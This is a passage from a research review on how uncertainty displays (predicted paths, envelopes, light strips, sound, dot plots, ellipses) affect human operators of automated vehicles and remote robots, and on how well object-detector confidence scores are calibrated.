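Transparency did better in the sorting task, but worse in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023). In the first of the paper's two online studies, 280 people each watched one two-minute video of a simulated automated drive. Most versions of the video showed the paths that the car planned for itself and predicted for other vehicles, drawn as a line, a double line or a cone. As the prediction became less certain, the path changed from blue to red in some versions, faded out in others, and did both or neither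 in the rest.

People reported understanding the system less well when the paths faded. Fading removes the far end of the path, which may be the part people need to see to know where a vehicle is going. The researchers left out blur, partly because viewers might take it as a sign of immature technology.

The results don't establish the abstract's claim that color conveyed uncertainty best. No design differed significantly from having no overlay, and the researchers write that none was clearly best. They chose a colored line for their second study partly because of Kunze and colleagues' sorting results, so that choice is not independent evidence that color works best.

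### Regions around a path

An interface can also draw a region containing everywhere the robot might go, with a wider region showing greater uncertainty. An ellipse on a map shows uncertainty about the robot's position in the same way. However, the region covers part of the scene, and the operator has to decide which part of the region to steer by.

Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, tested this with 24 people who had never operated a remote robot. Participants steered a simulated rover over moon-like terrain and saw the effect of each command 2.56 seconds later, the minimum round-trip delay between Earth and the Moon. Each person drove with delayed video alone and with three added displays. One showed when commands would take effect and made no measurable difference. Another drew the rover's predicted path, and the third drew an envelope around that path.

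The path display predicts the rover's motion from the speeds of its left and right wheels, $v_L$ and $v_R$, and the distance $d$ between them:

$$v = \frac{v_L + v_R}{2} \qquad\qquad \omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{d}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $\omega$ is the rate of turning. The envelope uses the same equations with the worst wheel speeds that slipping, slopes and uneven motors could cause in the simulation. It shows the limits of where the rover could go, but not which positions are most likely.

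Small wheel errors add up quickly. Suppose both wheels should turn at 0.20 m/s, but one slips and reaches only 0.19 m/s. If they are 0.3 m apart, the rover turns at about 0.033 radians per second. After a time $t$ it has drifted sideways by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\omega\,t^2$$

This is about 2 cm after 2.56 seconds. Doubling the delay would quadruple it to about 8.5 cm, so an envelope soon becomes too wide to steer by when the delay is long.

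| Display | Mean time to reach the target | Mental demand (0–20) | Feeling of control (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Video with path | 138.3 s | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Video with envelope | 184.8 s | 9.3 | 3.2 |

Participants were significantly faster with the path display than with either video alone or the envelope. The envelope significantly reduced mental demand compared with video alone, but the 14 seconds it saved could be due to chance. One participant said the envelope showed whether the rover would hit a rock. Another mostly watched a single point in the middle of it. Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that the envelope made uncertainty visible but didn't help people decide where to steer.

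The experiment was a weak test of the envelope's main benefit, which is to warn of collisions. Cliffs and other boundaries kept the rover from straying far, so the researchers measured time rather than accuracy. The displays also differed in more than the uncertainty they showed. The path display had separate lines for the two wheels and the center of the rover, while the envelope was a shaded cone. People might do better with the three lines and a faint region around them. A region that contained the rover's position 80% of the time would also be narrower than one for the worst case.

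Cardinaels and colleagues suggest keeping the path as the main display and shortening it, or fading parts of it, when the prediction is less reliable. Shortening seems safer, given what Colley and colleagues found about fading. It would also suit a learned policy whose candidate actions agree for the first second and then diverge, because the interface could draw the path only as far as they agree.

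Uncertainty displays may help operators more with decisions than with steering. Cardinaels and colleagues cite *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek, Goncalves and Johal, 2024) to support the view that showing a robot's uncertainty can help people keep control of a decision and decide well. If the uncertainty region touches a rock, an operator deciding whether to let the robot continue has a reason to stop it, even if the region doesn't help with steering.

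### Light and vibration at the edge of attention

People can notice a strip of lights changing color while they are looking at something else, and they can feel a seat vibrate without looking at anything. These signals can convey only a few levels of uncertainty, and they may interrupt people who don't need to respond.

*Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays* (Kunze, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) compared six ways of showing uncertainty by changing a 50 cm light strip. Twenty-five people in a driving simulator kept their eyes on a tablet, with the strip above it on the center console. For each way, they first saw four levels in order. They then saw the levels one at a time in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how well each matched the four they had seen.

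People recognized changes in the light's position most confidently, but they found position the least logical way to show uncertainty. Hue interrupted people the least and pulsing the most, and people rated both as logical. They identified only half of the movement levels correctly. For one level of brightness, the correct answer scored only 0.04 points higher than the next best. Lightness had scored well in the sorting task, where people could compare the levels side by side. The two displays were very different, but the contrast suggests that levels can be hard to recognize alone even when people can put them in order.

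The final design used color and the length of the lit section, with animation at the highest level and vibration in the seat. Kunze tested it against the heartbeat display in a simulator. Twenty-four people drove with each display in turn while searching for targets on a tablet. Each drive included fog and a single failure, as in the earlier heartbeat experiment.

| Measure | Heartbeat on instrument panel | Light strip and seat | Significant difference? |
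|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s | Yes |
| Time to take over | 1.99 s | 1.25 s | No |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.54 m/s² | 1.66 m/s² | No |
| Gaze on the road at highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% | Yes |
| Gaze on the display at highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Self-rated mental demand | 5.25 | 3.08 | Yes |
| Self-rated effort | 5.17 | 3.13 | Yes |

With the light strip and seat, drivers had a longer time to collision and found the drive less demanding. Twenty of the 24 preferred this display. One said the number needed checking more often because a change in it might go unnoticed, whereas a change in the light would be obvious. The size of the safety benefit is uncertain, since the test result Kunze reports implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 seconds for the difference in time to collision.

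Trust fell about equally with both displays as uncertainty rose, so the advantage of the light strip and seat probably came from where people looked rather than how much they trusted the car. This supports the idea that a display can make takeovers safer by directing attention, regardless of its effect on trust.

The experiment can't show which feature mattered most, because the displays differed in several ways. The light strip was just above the tablet, while the heartbeat was behind the steering wheel. Part of the benefit may also have come from the seat vibration acting as an early alarm. A fairer comparison would put the number above the tablet and add the same vibration to both displays.

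For a remote robot, the equivalent might be a colored border around the video and a vibration in the hand controller. These would work well for getting the attention of someone supervising several robots. But a red border can't show whether the problem is the robot's position or its grasp, so the operator would then need a more detailed display.

### Sound

A sound can vary in pitch, volume or rhythm, and operators can hear it wherever they are looking. But it may compete with speech and other alarms, and operators can't check it again once it has stopped.

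*Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared sound, vibration and a visual signal as ways to convey a car's confidence in critical traffic situations. In a virtual-reality driving simulation, 34 people tried all three, and the researchers compared these with a version that gave no confidence information. Sound and vibration improved user experience, trust and perceived safety, but the study does not report the same benefits for the visual signal. People also interacted less with their side task in critical situations when they had confidence information.

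The drop in side-task use is a change in behavior, and probably a useful one. The other results are about attitudes, and it is unclear whether they are desirable, because in critical situations a confidence signal should sometimes make people trust the car less. These results don't show whether people would take over sooner or more safely with sound than with vibration.

### Overlays that people only watched

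The two 2023 studies by Colley and colleagues and the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues measured only attitudes. Participants watched videos and rated the experience, but could not take over.

In their second study, Colley and colleagues used video of a real drive and real prediction software. The 238 participants saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Colors on every path showed uncertainty. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 with the car's own path and 3.41 without it. The abstract also reports higher perceived safety with the predicted paths of other vehicles, but the results section reports that this difference is not significant.

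People who saw the predicted paths gave the car higher ratings for steering and for braking and acceleration, although everyone watched the same drive and a human was driving throughout. The overlay therefore improved people's opinion of the same driving. An attractive display could similarly make operators overestimate a robot. It's unclear from this study what the uncertainty colors contributed, since no version had paths without them.

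Jansen and colleagues studied how people respond to seeing such overlays repeatedly. Fifty people watched videos of real commutes every morning and evening for three days. Colors marked vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and icons showed whether the software expected a pedestrian to cross. Viewers saw much of the uncertainty through the software's actual mistakes, such as a badly fitting outline or a misplaced icon, with no score attached.

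Participants' trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, but they had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions. Familiarity alone could explain at least some of the rise, and higher trust isn't evidence that people became better at spotting the software's errors. Participants wanted to be able to intervene and to see the car's intended path. The request for a path is consistent with the rover experiment, where the predicted path was the most useful display.

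The table shows what each comparison asked people to do.

| Encoding | Study | Task | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, blur, flashing and eight others | Kunze and colleagues | Sort pictures by urgency | Order, preference | Hue best; blur and grain weak |
| Six changes in a light strip | Kunze and colleagues | Identify levels while looking at a tablet | Recognition, ratings | Position clearest but least logical; hue least interrupting |
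| Light strip and seat, or heartbeat with number | Kunze | Take over a simulated car | Driving, gaze, trust, workload | Longer time to collision and lower workload with light and seat |
| Visual signal, sound or vibration | *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* | Ride in a simulated car with a side task | Attitudes, side-task use | Sound and vibration improved attitudes |
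| Predicted path or envelope | Cardinaels and colleagues | Steer a rover with delayed video | Time, pauses, workload | Path faster; envelope only less demanding |
| Colored or fading paths | Colley and colleagues, first study | Watch one video | Attitudes only | None clearly better than no overlay |
| Colored paths of own car and others | Colley and colleagues, second study | Watch one video | Attitudes only | Own path raised trust |
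| Object colors and pedestrian icons | Jansen and colleagues | Watch videos for three days | Attitudes only | Trust and perceived safety rose |

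## Why are probabilities hard to read under time pressure?

An operator can read an accurate uncertainty display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. They may take a 70% chance of success to mean the robot will succeed, treat the edge of an uncertainty ellipse as a hard limit, or misjudge which event a percentage next to a mug refers to. A handover that lasts a few seconds leaves little time to catch these mistakes, and few experiments have used deadlines that short.

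### Taking a probability as a yes or a no

Suppose a robot displays a 70% chance that it will fetch a glass mug successfully. If that figure is accurate, about three in ten such attempts will fail, but a busy operator may read it as "it will work" and turn to another robot.

The operator does have to turn the probability into a decision at some point. The mistake is to use the same cutoff regardless of what a failure would cost. Let $p$ be the chance of success. If stepping in takes one minute and always works, and a failure takes $C$ minutes to put right, the operator should step in whenever

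$$(1-p)\,C > 1$$

If stepping in takes one minute and a broken mug takes 10 minutes to clear up, stepping in is worthwhile whenever the robot's chance of success is below 90%. For a soft toy that takes two minutes to pick up, the cutoff is 50%. At a 70% chance of success, the operator should help with the mug and leave the toy to the robot.

People's cutoffs also depend on how the probability is shown. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2023), 98 people imagined living in a cabin threatened by wildfire. They saw the chance that the cabin would burn, either as a number such as "60 in 100" or as a grid of colored icons, and chose to stay or leave. A correct choice earned five cents, leaving always cost two, and staying in a cabin that burned cost ten. With these payments, leaving is the better choice once the cabin's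 chance of burning exceeds 35%.

Only four of the 98 people used the same cutoff for every format. Overall, people were more likely to leave when they saw icons than when they saw numbers, although both showed the same probability. Similarly, an operator could step in at different levels of risk on two interfaces that display the same estimate.

A more basic mistake is to overlook the uncertainty. Matzen and colleagues describe weather research by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people saw a range of possible temperatures and mistook it for the day's high and low. Joslyn and LeClerc call this a deterministic construal error, because people interpret uncertainty as a definite fact. An operator could similarly mistake the position ellipse on a robot's map for the floor area the robot occupies, and might check that area for obstacles without considering that the robot could be at another bay.

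### Treating the edge of an ellipse as a limit

The cone on many hurricane forecast maps covers about two-thirds of the storm's likely tracks. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* summarizes research in which people saw no risk outside the cone, although about a third of the tracks end up there. Operators can easily make the same mistake with a position ellipse, because its edge is a line that the software draws through a distribution that continues past it. In Cardinaels and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the edge of the envelope around the rover's path marked the worst case in the simulation.

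How much lies outside depends on the size of the ellipse, and the familiar figures of 68% and 95% give the wrong answer. They apply to errors along one line. If the errors in two dimensions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an ellipse drawn at $k$ standard deviations contains the true position with probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-k^2/2}$$

The 39% figure for the ellipse is lower than the 68% figure for one dimension because the error has to be small in both directions at once. For two independent errors, the chance that each is within one standard deviation is 0.683 × 0.683, or about 47%. These limits form a rectangle, and the ellipse fits inside it but leaves out the corners, which reduces the chance to 39%.

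Suppose the robot's position has a standard deviation of 20 cm along the aisle and 5 cm toward the shelf.

| Standard deviations | Reach along the aisle | Reach toward the shelf | True position inside the ellipse | Same multiple in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 5 cm | 39% | 68% |
| 2 | 40 cm | 10 cm | 86% | 95% |
| 2.45 | 49 cm | 12 cm | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 60 cm | 15 cm | 99% | 99.7% |

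Suppose the arm will hit a shelf upright if the robot is more than 25 cm to the right of its estimated position. The ellipse for one standard deviation extends only 20 cm to the right, so an operator who treats its edge as a limit would let the arm move. The same operator would stop the arm if shown the ellipse for two standard deviations, which extends past 25 cm. The chance of a collision is about 11% in both cases. The operator also can't work out this chance from the share of cases inside the ellipse, because a collision depends only on the error to the right.

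An early add-on for rviz, the usual visualization program for robots that run on the Robot Operating System, draws position ellipses with a default "Scale" of 2. Its documentation describes this setting only as the scaling of the ellipse. In the display now built into rviz, Scale is the number of standard deviations, and the default is 1. If the add-on's setting also counts standard deviations, the same estimate appears by default as an ellipse covering 86% of the probability in the add-on and 39% in the built-in display.

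A scale of 2 could also mean that the program doubles the variance instead of the standard deviation, in which case the ellipse reaches only 1.41 standard deviations and contains 63% of cases. Developers can check by displaying a position with a variance of 1 m² on each axis and measuring the ellipse's radius, which is 2 m if the setting counts standard deviations. For a three-dimensional position, such as a gripper's, the shares are lower than in two dimensions, at 20% for one standard deviation and 74% for two. An interface that sizes its ellipse to contain 95% of cases and labels it "95%" would spare operators this arithmetic.

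Replacing the edge with a gradual fade can change how much risk people see. In *Transparent Risks*, people who saw wildfire risk shown as varying transparency chose to evacuate less often, and adding clear borders between risk levels only partly removed the effect. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* reports a shift in the other direction. Its 81 participants, who lived near a volcano in New Zealand, made more cautious decisions under pressure when maps showed zones grading from low to high hazard than when they showed separate hazard areas. Designers would therefore have to test whether a softer boundary makes operators bolder or more careful.

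### Not knowing what the percentage refers to

A label of "80%" beside a mug could mean that the object is probably a mug, that the next grasp will probably work, or that the robot has succeeded at similar tasks in the past. It might also apply to either one attempt or a whole order. If an order has five items and the robot has an independent 80% chance of delivering each one, its chance of delivering all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

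The direction of a scale can be unclear too. In a military simulation in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), a bar filled as the software's estimated probability that an approaching soldier was an enemy increased. An empty bar meant that the soldier was certainly friendly, and a half-full bar meant the greatest uncertainty. Someone who took the bar for a general confidence level would misread both ends.

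*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people without robotics training interpret these figures. Robot foundation models are models, including many VLAs, that can attempt a wide range of tasks. The study used real results and videos for 16 household tasks that robot arms had performed in published evaluations.

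The researchers recruited 112 people online and analyzed 101. For each task, participants read the request, saw a still image and received some combination of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate for the task
- a description of how it was most likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed at that similar task

Each participant saw all 16 combinations, including one with no information. After rating the robot, they watched it succeed or fail, with the outcome drawn at random according to its real success rate. The "estimates" were measured results, so they were more accurate than a robot's own predictions would usually be.

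Each kind of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates had larger effects than failure descriptions. People were also more comfortable with the robot when its success rate was higher. Afterward, 79% agreed that the estimated success rate was useful, and 84% agreed that the success rate on a similar task was useful. For the corresponding failure descriptions, 63% and 71% agreed.

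Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were correct 61.9% of the time when they had it. Someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better, because the average success rate was about 66%. But the 61.9% may understate how much people understood, because Sheidlower and colleagues derived the predictions from ratings of the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". They counted agreement as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure.

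When people expressed the highest confidence in the robot, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may have expected more success than the estimates justified, which would fit the tendency to read a high probability as a yes. But the top answer on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily mean certainty. Five participants described using cutoffs, and one of them considered rates below 70% unreliable.

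The study also shows how easily people could confuse success rates for different tasks. In its example, a robot asked to move a bottle of tea has an estimated success rate of 20%, shown with a rate of 80% on a similar task. A hurried operator who sees only the 80% would overestimate the robot's chance of moving the bottle. Participants had time to think, and 19 said that their use of past results depended on how similar the tasks were. One would ignore results from a task that was too different.

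A success rate of 90% does not show what happens in the other 10% of attempts. Describing the possible failure can make this clearer. For example, a warning that the robot may pick up the wrong bottle directs attention to the choice of object. Participants also wanted to know how bad a failure would be. In a follow-up study, 14 people watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf, and one worried that a dropped can would damage a tiled floor.

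These participants decided before the task began whether they would want a robot to do it. The online study took about 34 minutes, roughly two minutes per task including the video and questions. It therefore shows what people can do with written success rates when nothing is urgent. Sheidlower and colleagues did not test other formats or ask anyone to take control of a robot.

### Counting dots at the bus stop

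A quantile dot plot shows a probability as dots that people can count. The software divides the distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws one dot for each, so each of 20 dots stands for 5%. For the robot beside the upright, two of the 20 dots would lie beyond the collision point. The operator could see a risk of about one in ten without knowing what a standard deviation is.

Kay and colleagues developed quantile dotplots in 2016 for a bus-arrival app, according to *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018). People's estimates of a probability were about 1.15 times as precise with 20 dots as with a smooth curve. When the true probability was 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with the dots, compared with 13 with the curve. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared,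 probably because people stopped counting and judged the area instead.

More precise estimates may not lead to better decisions, so Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions directly. They had 408 people choose when to leave for a bus, up to 40 times each. Participants earned coins for time spent on enjoyable activities, lost coins for waiting at the stop, and saw the outcome after each choice. Different groups saw dot plots, curves, intervals or written probabilities, and a control group saw only the most likely arrival time.

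By the last decision, people shown 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than the control group. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked almost as well, although earlier research had found such curves confusing.

The control group still achieved about 92% of the best payoff, so most of the available benefit came from knowing the most likely arrival time. People also needed practice with the dots. In pilot tests, their improvement leveled off after about 30 decisions. An operator who handles many similar stops a day could get that practice if the interface showed how each attempt turned out, but someone who takes over once a month could not.

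The session lasted 10 minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per decision, including instructions and feedback. That is quick for planning a trip but longer than many handovers.

### Decisions against the clock

In the heartbeat experiment, drivers received the takeover request seven seconds before a possible collision and first responded about two seconds later. Only a few experiments on reading uncertainty have used times close to these.

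Cheong and colleagues (2016) provide the clearest comparison of formats, and their wildfire task inspired the cabin experiment. In three experiments, 180 people used text or maps that showed the risk in different ways to decide whether to leave their homes. According to the University of Melbourne's *Red Alert*, participants had five seconds per decision in one experiment and a competing task in another.

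According to Matzen and colleagues' summary of the study by Cheong and colleagues, people chose correctly more often with numbers when they had time, but under time pressure they did significantly worse with numbers than with maps. Cheong and colleagues found that format made little difference without time pressure, so the poor result under pressure matters more than any advantage numbers had without it. Color hue did best under pressure and had also done well in the sorting task.

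Probabilities are hard to read under time pressure, probably because the operator has to find the number, work out what it refers to and compare it with a cutoff. The operator can respond to a familiar color without taking all of these steps, although the color gives no better information about risk.

Even a simple comparison is harder when people are doing something else. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) showed people a colored map and a legend for 1.75 seconds and asked which side had the greater values. About half of the 117 people analyzed also had to respond to phone messages that mentioned pets. This group made more errors on the map task, and their odds of missing the deadline were about six times as high as the other group's, based on the published coefficients.

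People given both tasks missed deadlines least often when the legend used darker colors for greater values and placed "greater" at the top, as people expect. Reversing either feature made them miss more often. The experiment did not involve probabilities, but it applies fairly directly to robot interfaces. If one bar rises with confidence and the bar beside it rises with uncertainty, a distracted operator may not have time to work out what each one means.

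Response times in Gardony and colleagues' simulation averaged 3.3 seconds and were the closest to those of a handover. Soldiers in virtual reality identified an approaching figure as friend or enemy from its camouflage while watching nearby windows for civilians. They saw the software's threat estimate as a bar, as a row of ten dots, or not at all.

There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate in the 29 soldiers analyzed. When the camouflage was clear but the figure was far away, both displays removed the soldiers' usual caution about identifying someone as an enemy. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that soldiers relied more on the software when they couldn't see well. The row of dots showed only one rounded probability, so this result is not evidence against quantile dot plots, which show a whole distribution. But it suggests that dividing a bar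 into countable parts isn't enough to improve quick decisions.

With more time, people may respond to uncertainty mainly by becoming more cautious. In a Swiss experiment reported in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 34 people without relevant expertise chose among six helicopter landing sites on a map. Half had 25 seconds per map. On some maps, dots marked areas where the slope was uncertain.

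Neither the dots nor the deadline significantly changed accuracy. But the analysis left out the roughly 10% of timed decisions that ran out of time, even though a helicopter pilot who hasn't chosen a site can't land. The deadline did not increase self-reported stress, so the experiment tested only mild time pressure. When two sites were both acceptable, showing uncertainty roughly quadrupled the odds of choosing the one with the gentler slope, even though it was further from the person needing rescue. The study's explanation is loss aversion, but the choice may also have been sensible, because a moderately steep site in an uncertain area could turn out to be too steep.

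In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators had a few minutes to identify objects in an air-defense task. Those shown the uncertainty in the sensor data were similarly cautious. They labeled more objects hostile or suspect and needed fewer attempts to reach a final answer, but were no more accurate. A robot operator who reacted the same way would stop the robot more often but be no better at judging when it was about to fail.

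Showing uncertainty may also make people less confident without making their decisions worse. In the helicopter experiment, it slightly reduced participants' confidence. It had the same effect on expert users in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), where confidence was not significantly related to performance. Asking operators how confident they feel is therefore a poor way to choose between displays.

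### A few levels or the whole distribution?

An operator with only seconds to act has few options, such as stopping the robot, taking control or letting it continue. A display with two or three levels of uncertainty can match those options directly. The wildfire result supports this kind of simplicity, as does a defense review by DST Group, an Australian research agency. The review describes a target-identification task in which people did worse with both a symbol for uncertainty and written confidence than with the symbol alone.

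The drawback is that the designer has to choose the cutoffs in advance. A green light for any chance of success above 60% would suit the soft toy but not the glass mug. Operators who see the full distribution can apply a cutoff that fits the object and its surroundings.

The bus experiment shows the risk of choosing one summary for everyone. Some participants saw only a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When that chance was 60% or 99%, they eventually did nearly as well as people with the better graphics. When it was 85%, they learned little and did about as well as people who saw no uncertainty at all. It's unclear from the experiment why the middle value did worst, and a designer would have had no obvious reason to avoid it.

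A full distribution can also be easy to use if its form matches the decision. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) had 15 submarine officers judge whether they knew the location of a sonar contact well enough to act. The officers were more accurate when the uncertainty was shown as an area on a map than as a table of possible courses, speeds and distances. The difference was significant only for the eight who did not teach this skill, and the map brought them close to the level of the experts who did. An operator deciding whether a robot is at the right bay should likewise find an ellipse over the shelf plan easier to use than a list of variances.

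The better choice therefore depends on whether the robot can wait. If it is still moving, a coarse level tied to an action is safer, as long as the cutoff reflects how serious a failure would be in that situation. The label should name the action, for example "stop the arm", because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. Once the robot has stopped, the operator has time to read an ellipse with a stated percentage or a plot with 20 dots.

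No experiment here tested that sequence, and the order may matter. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research in which people decided more cautiously when they saw verbal and numerical uncertainty together. A coarse warning that stays on the screen after the robot has stopped may therefore keep operators from resuming a task that the detailed display shows to be safe.

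## How reliable are detection confidence and localization estimates?

The uncertainty shown to an operator may not match the robot's actual errors. In recent tests, some object detectors gave confidence scores far from the share of bounding boxes that were correct, and several position filters reported millimeters of uncertainty when their estimates were off by centimeters or more. Recalibration can correct many of these numbers, but it needs labeled examples that resemble the conditions of use, and it can't reveal an object the detector missed.

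### What a detection score measures

*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) points out that whether a detector is calibrated depends on how closely a box must match the object to count as correct. The usual measure of this match is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, this ratio is 0.5, which just meets the common cutoff of 0.5 but fails a stricter one. The same confidence score could therefore be accurate as the chance that a mug is there but too high as the chance that the box is good enough to guide a gripper.

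Training can make a network's confidence scores too high. A network learns by raising the probability it gives to the right label for each training image. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this continues even after the network labels almost every training image correctly, because higher confidence still lowers the training loss. In one of their networks, late training reduced the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

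Removing duplicate boxes can add to the problem. Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues found in *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) that this step can make well-calibrated scores overconfident. A likely reason is that the highest of several imprecise scores tends to be too high. If five scores scatter around a correct value of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest will average about 0.72.

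Software hides every box that scores below a threshold, but the same threshold can have very different effects on different detectors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested four detectors on forest images that contained no people. At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP reported about 21 people per image, GroundingDINO gave false alarms in 27% of the images, and OWLv2 gave none. An operator who has learned what a score of 0.25 means on one robot can't assume it means the same on a robot with a different detector.

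Lowering the confidence threshold reveals more objects but also produces more false alarms. In a drone-tracking test in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a threshold of 0.001 produced correct detections, but also about 16,500 false ones. At 0.1, almost no correct detections remained after tracking, partly because the tracker needed a score above 0.7 to start following an object.

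### From overconfident to better-calibrated networks

Guo and colleagues brought wide attention to overconfidence in 2017. They measured it with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For one 110-layer image classifier, the gap was 16.5 percentage points. They reduced it to 1.3 points with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

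$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the raw scores are 4 for "mug" and 2 for "bowl", with no other candidates, the confidence in "mug" is 88% when $T = 1$ and 73% when $T = 2$, but the label is "mug" in both cases. Engineers choose $T$ using labeled images that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues assumed that these images came from the same distribution as those the network would see in use.

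In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The table shows their classifiers' calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Method | Median error across distortions | Error exceeded in the worst quarter |
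|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than on undistorted images. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit on a smaller image collection, though a robot would still have to run all five.

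*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as images became more distorted. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't have to bring overconfidence. But these networks only had to label whole images. A detector also has to locate each object, so the improvement may not carry over to a robot looking for a mug on a crowded shelf.

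### Detectors in fog and at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them in conditions absent from the training data. Accuracy here means mAP50, a standard score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms.

| Detector | Calibration error: clear | Fog | Night | Accuracy: clear | Loss of accuracy at night |
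|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.67 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.68 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.56 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.579 | 0.28 | 63% |

For DETR at night, confidence and the share of correct boxes differed by an average of 58 percentage points. Faster R-CNN's calibration worsened in fog but its accuracy did not fall, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

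The three YOLO detectors have calibration errors of about two percentage points or less in every condition. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that low-confidence boxes, which cluster near zero, can dominate this measure. Suppose a detector produces 950 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 50 boxes with a score of 0.90, of which 60% are correct. Its calibration error is only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, but the boxes an operator would see are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Whether YOLO's low errors hide such a gap depends on how many low-confidence boxes were included in the average. Calibration error computed only on boxes above the display threshold would be more useful to operators.

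The comparison has other weaknesses. DETR was inaccurate even in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with the same learning rate, which may not have suited it. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different datasets, so the results may partly reflect different cameras and streets. The overall drop in accuracy at night gives trucks as much weight as cars, although the night images contained only 22 trucks. Accuracy fell by 22–34% for cars and by 35–49% for people.

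Distribution shift can also make scores too low. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, describes errors in both directions that vary with the object's type, size and position in the image. An operator therefore can't correct for a dark storeroom by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### An object without a box

Mahin and colleagues' results for people show why the visible scores can be reassuring when the detector is failing. YOLO11m's "person" boxes were correct 75% of the time by day and 74% at night, but the share of people it detected fell from 55% to 36%. An operator checking the boxes at night would have found them about as reliable as by day, even though almost two-thirds of the people had no box.

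*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar result from Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another. At the threshold chosen for use, most of the detector's errors were missed objects.

A missed object is the worst case for someone searching for the cause of a failure, because the interface has no low confidence score to display for it. Examining the detector's internal activity does not solve this. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses that activity to estimate the probability that each bounding box is wrong, but it has to count missed objects separately because they have no box.

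Detectors can also miss objects in good images. *DASH* (2025) reports, from a manual check of images, that OWLv2 failed to recognize clearly visible pots and faucets. If a robot reports no mug on a well-lit shelf, the operator still has to look for one.

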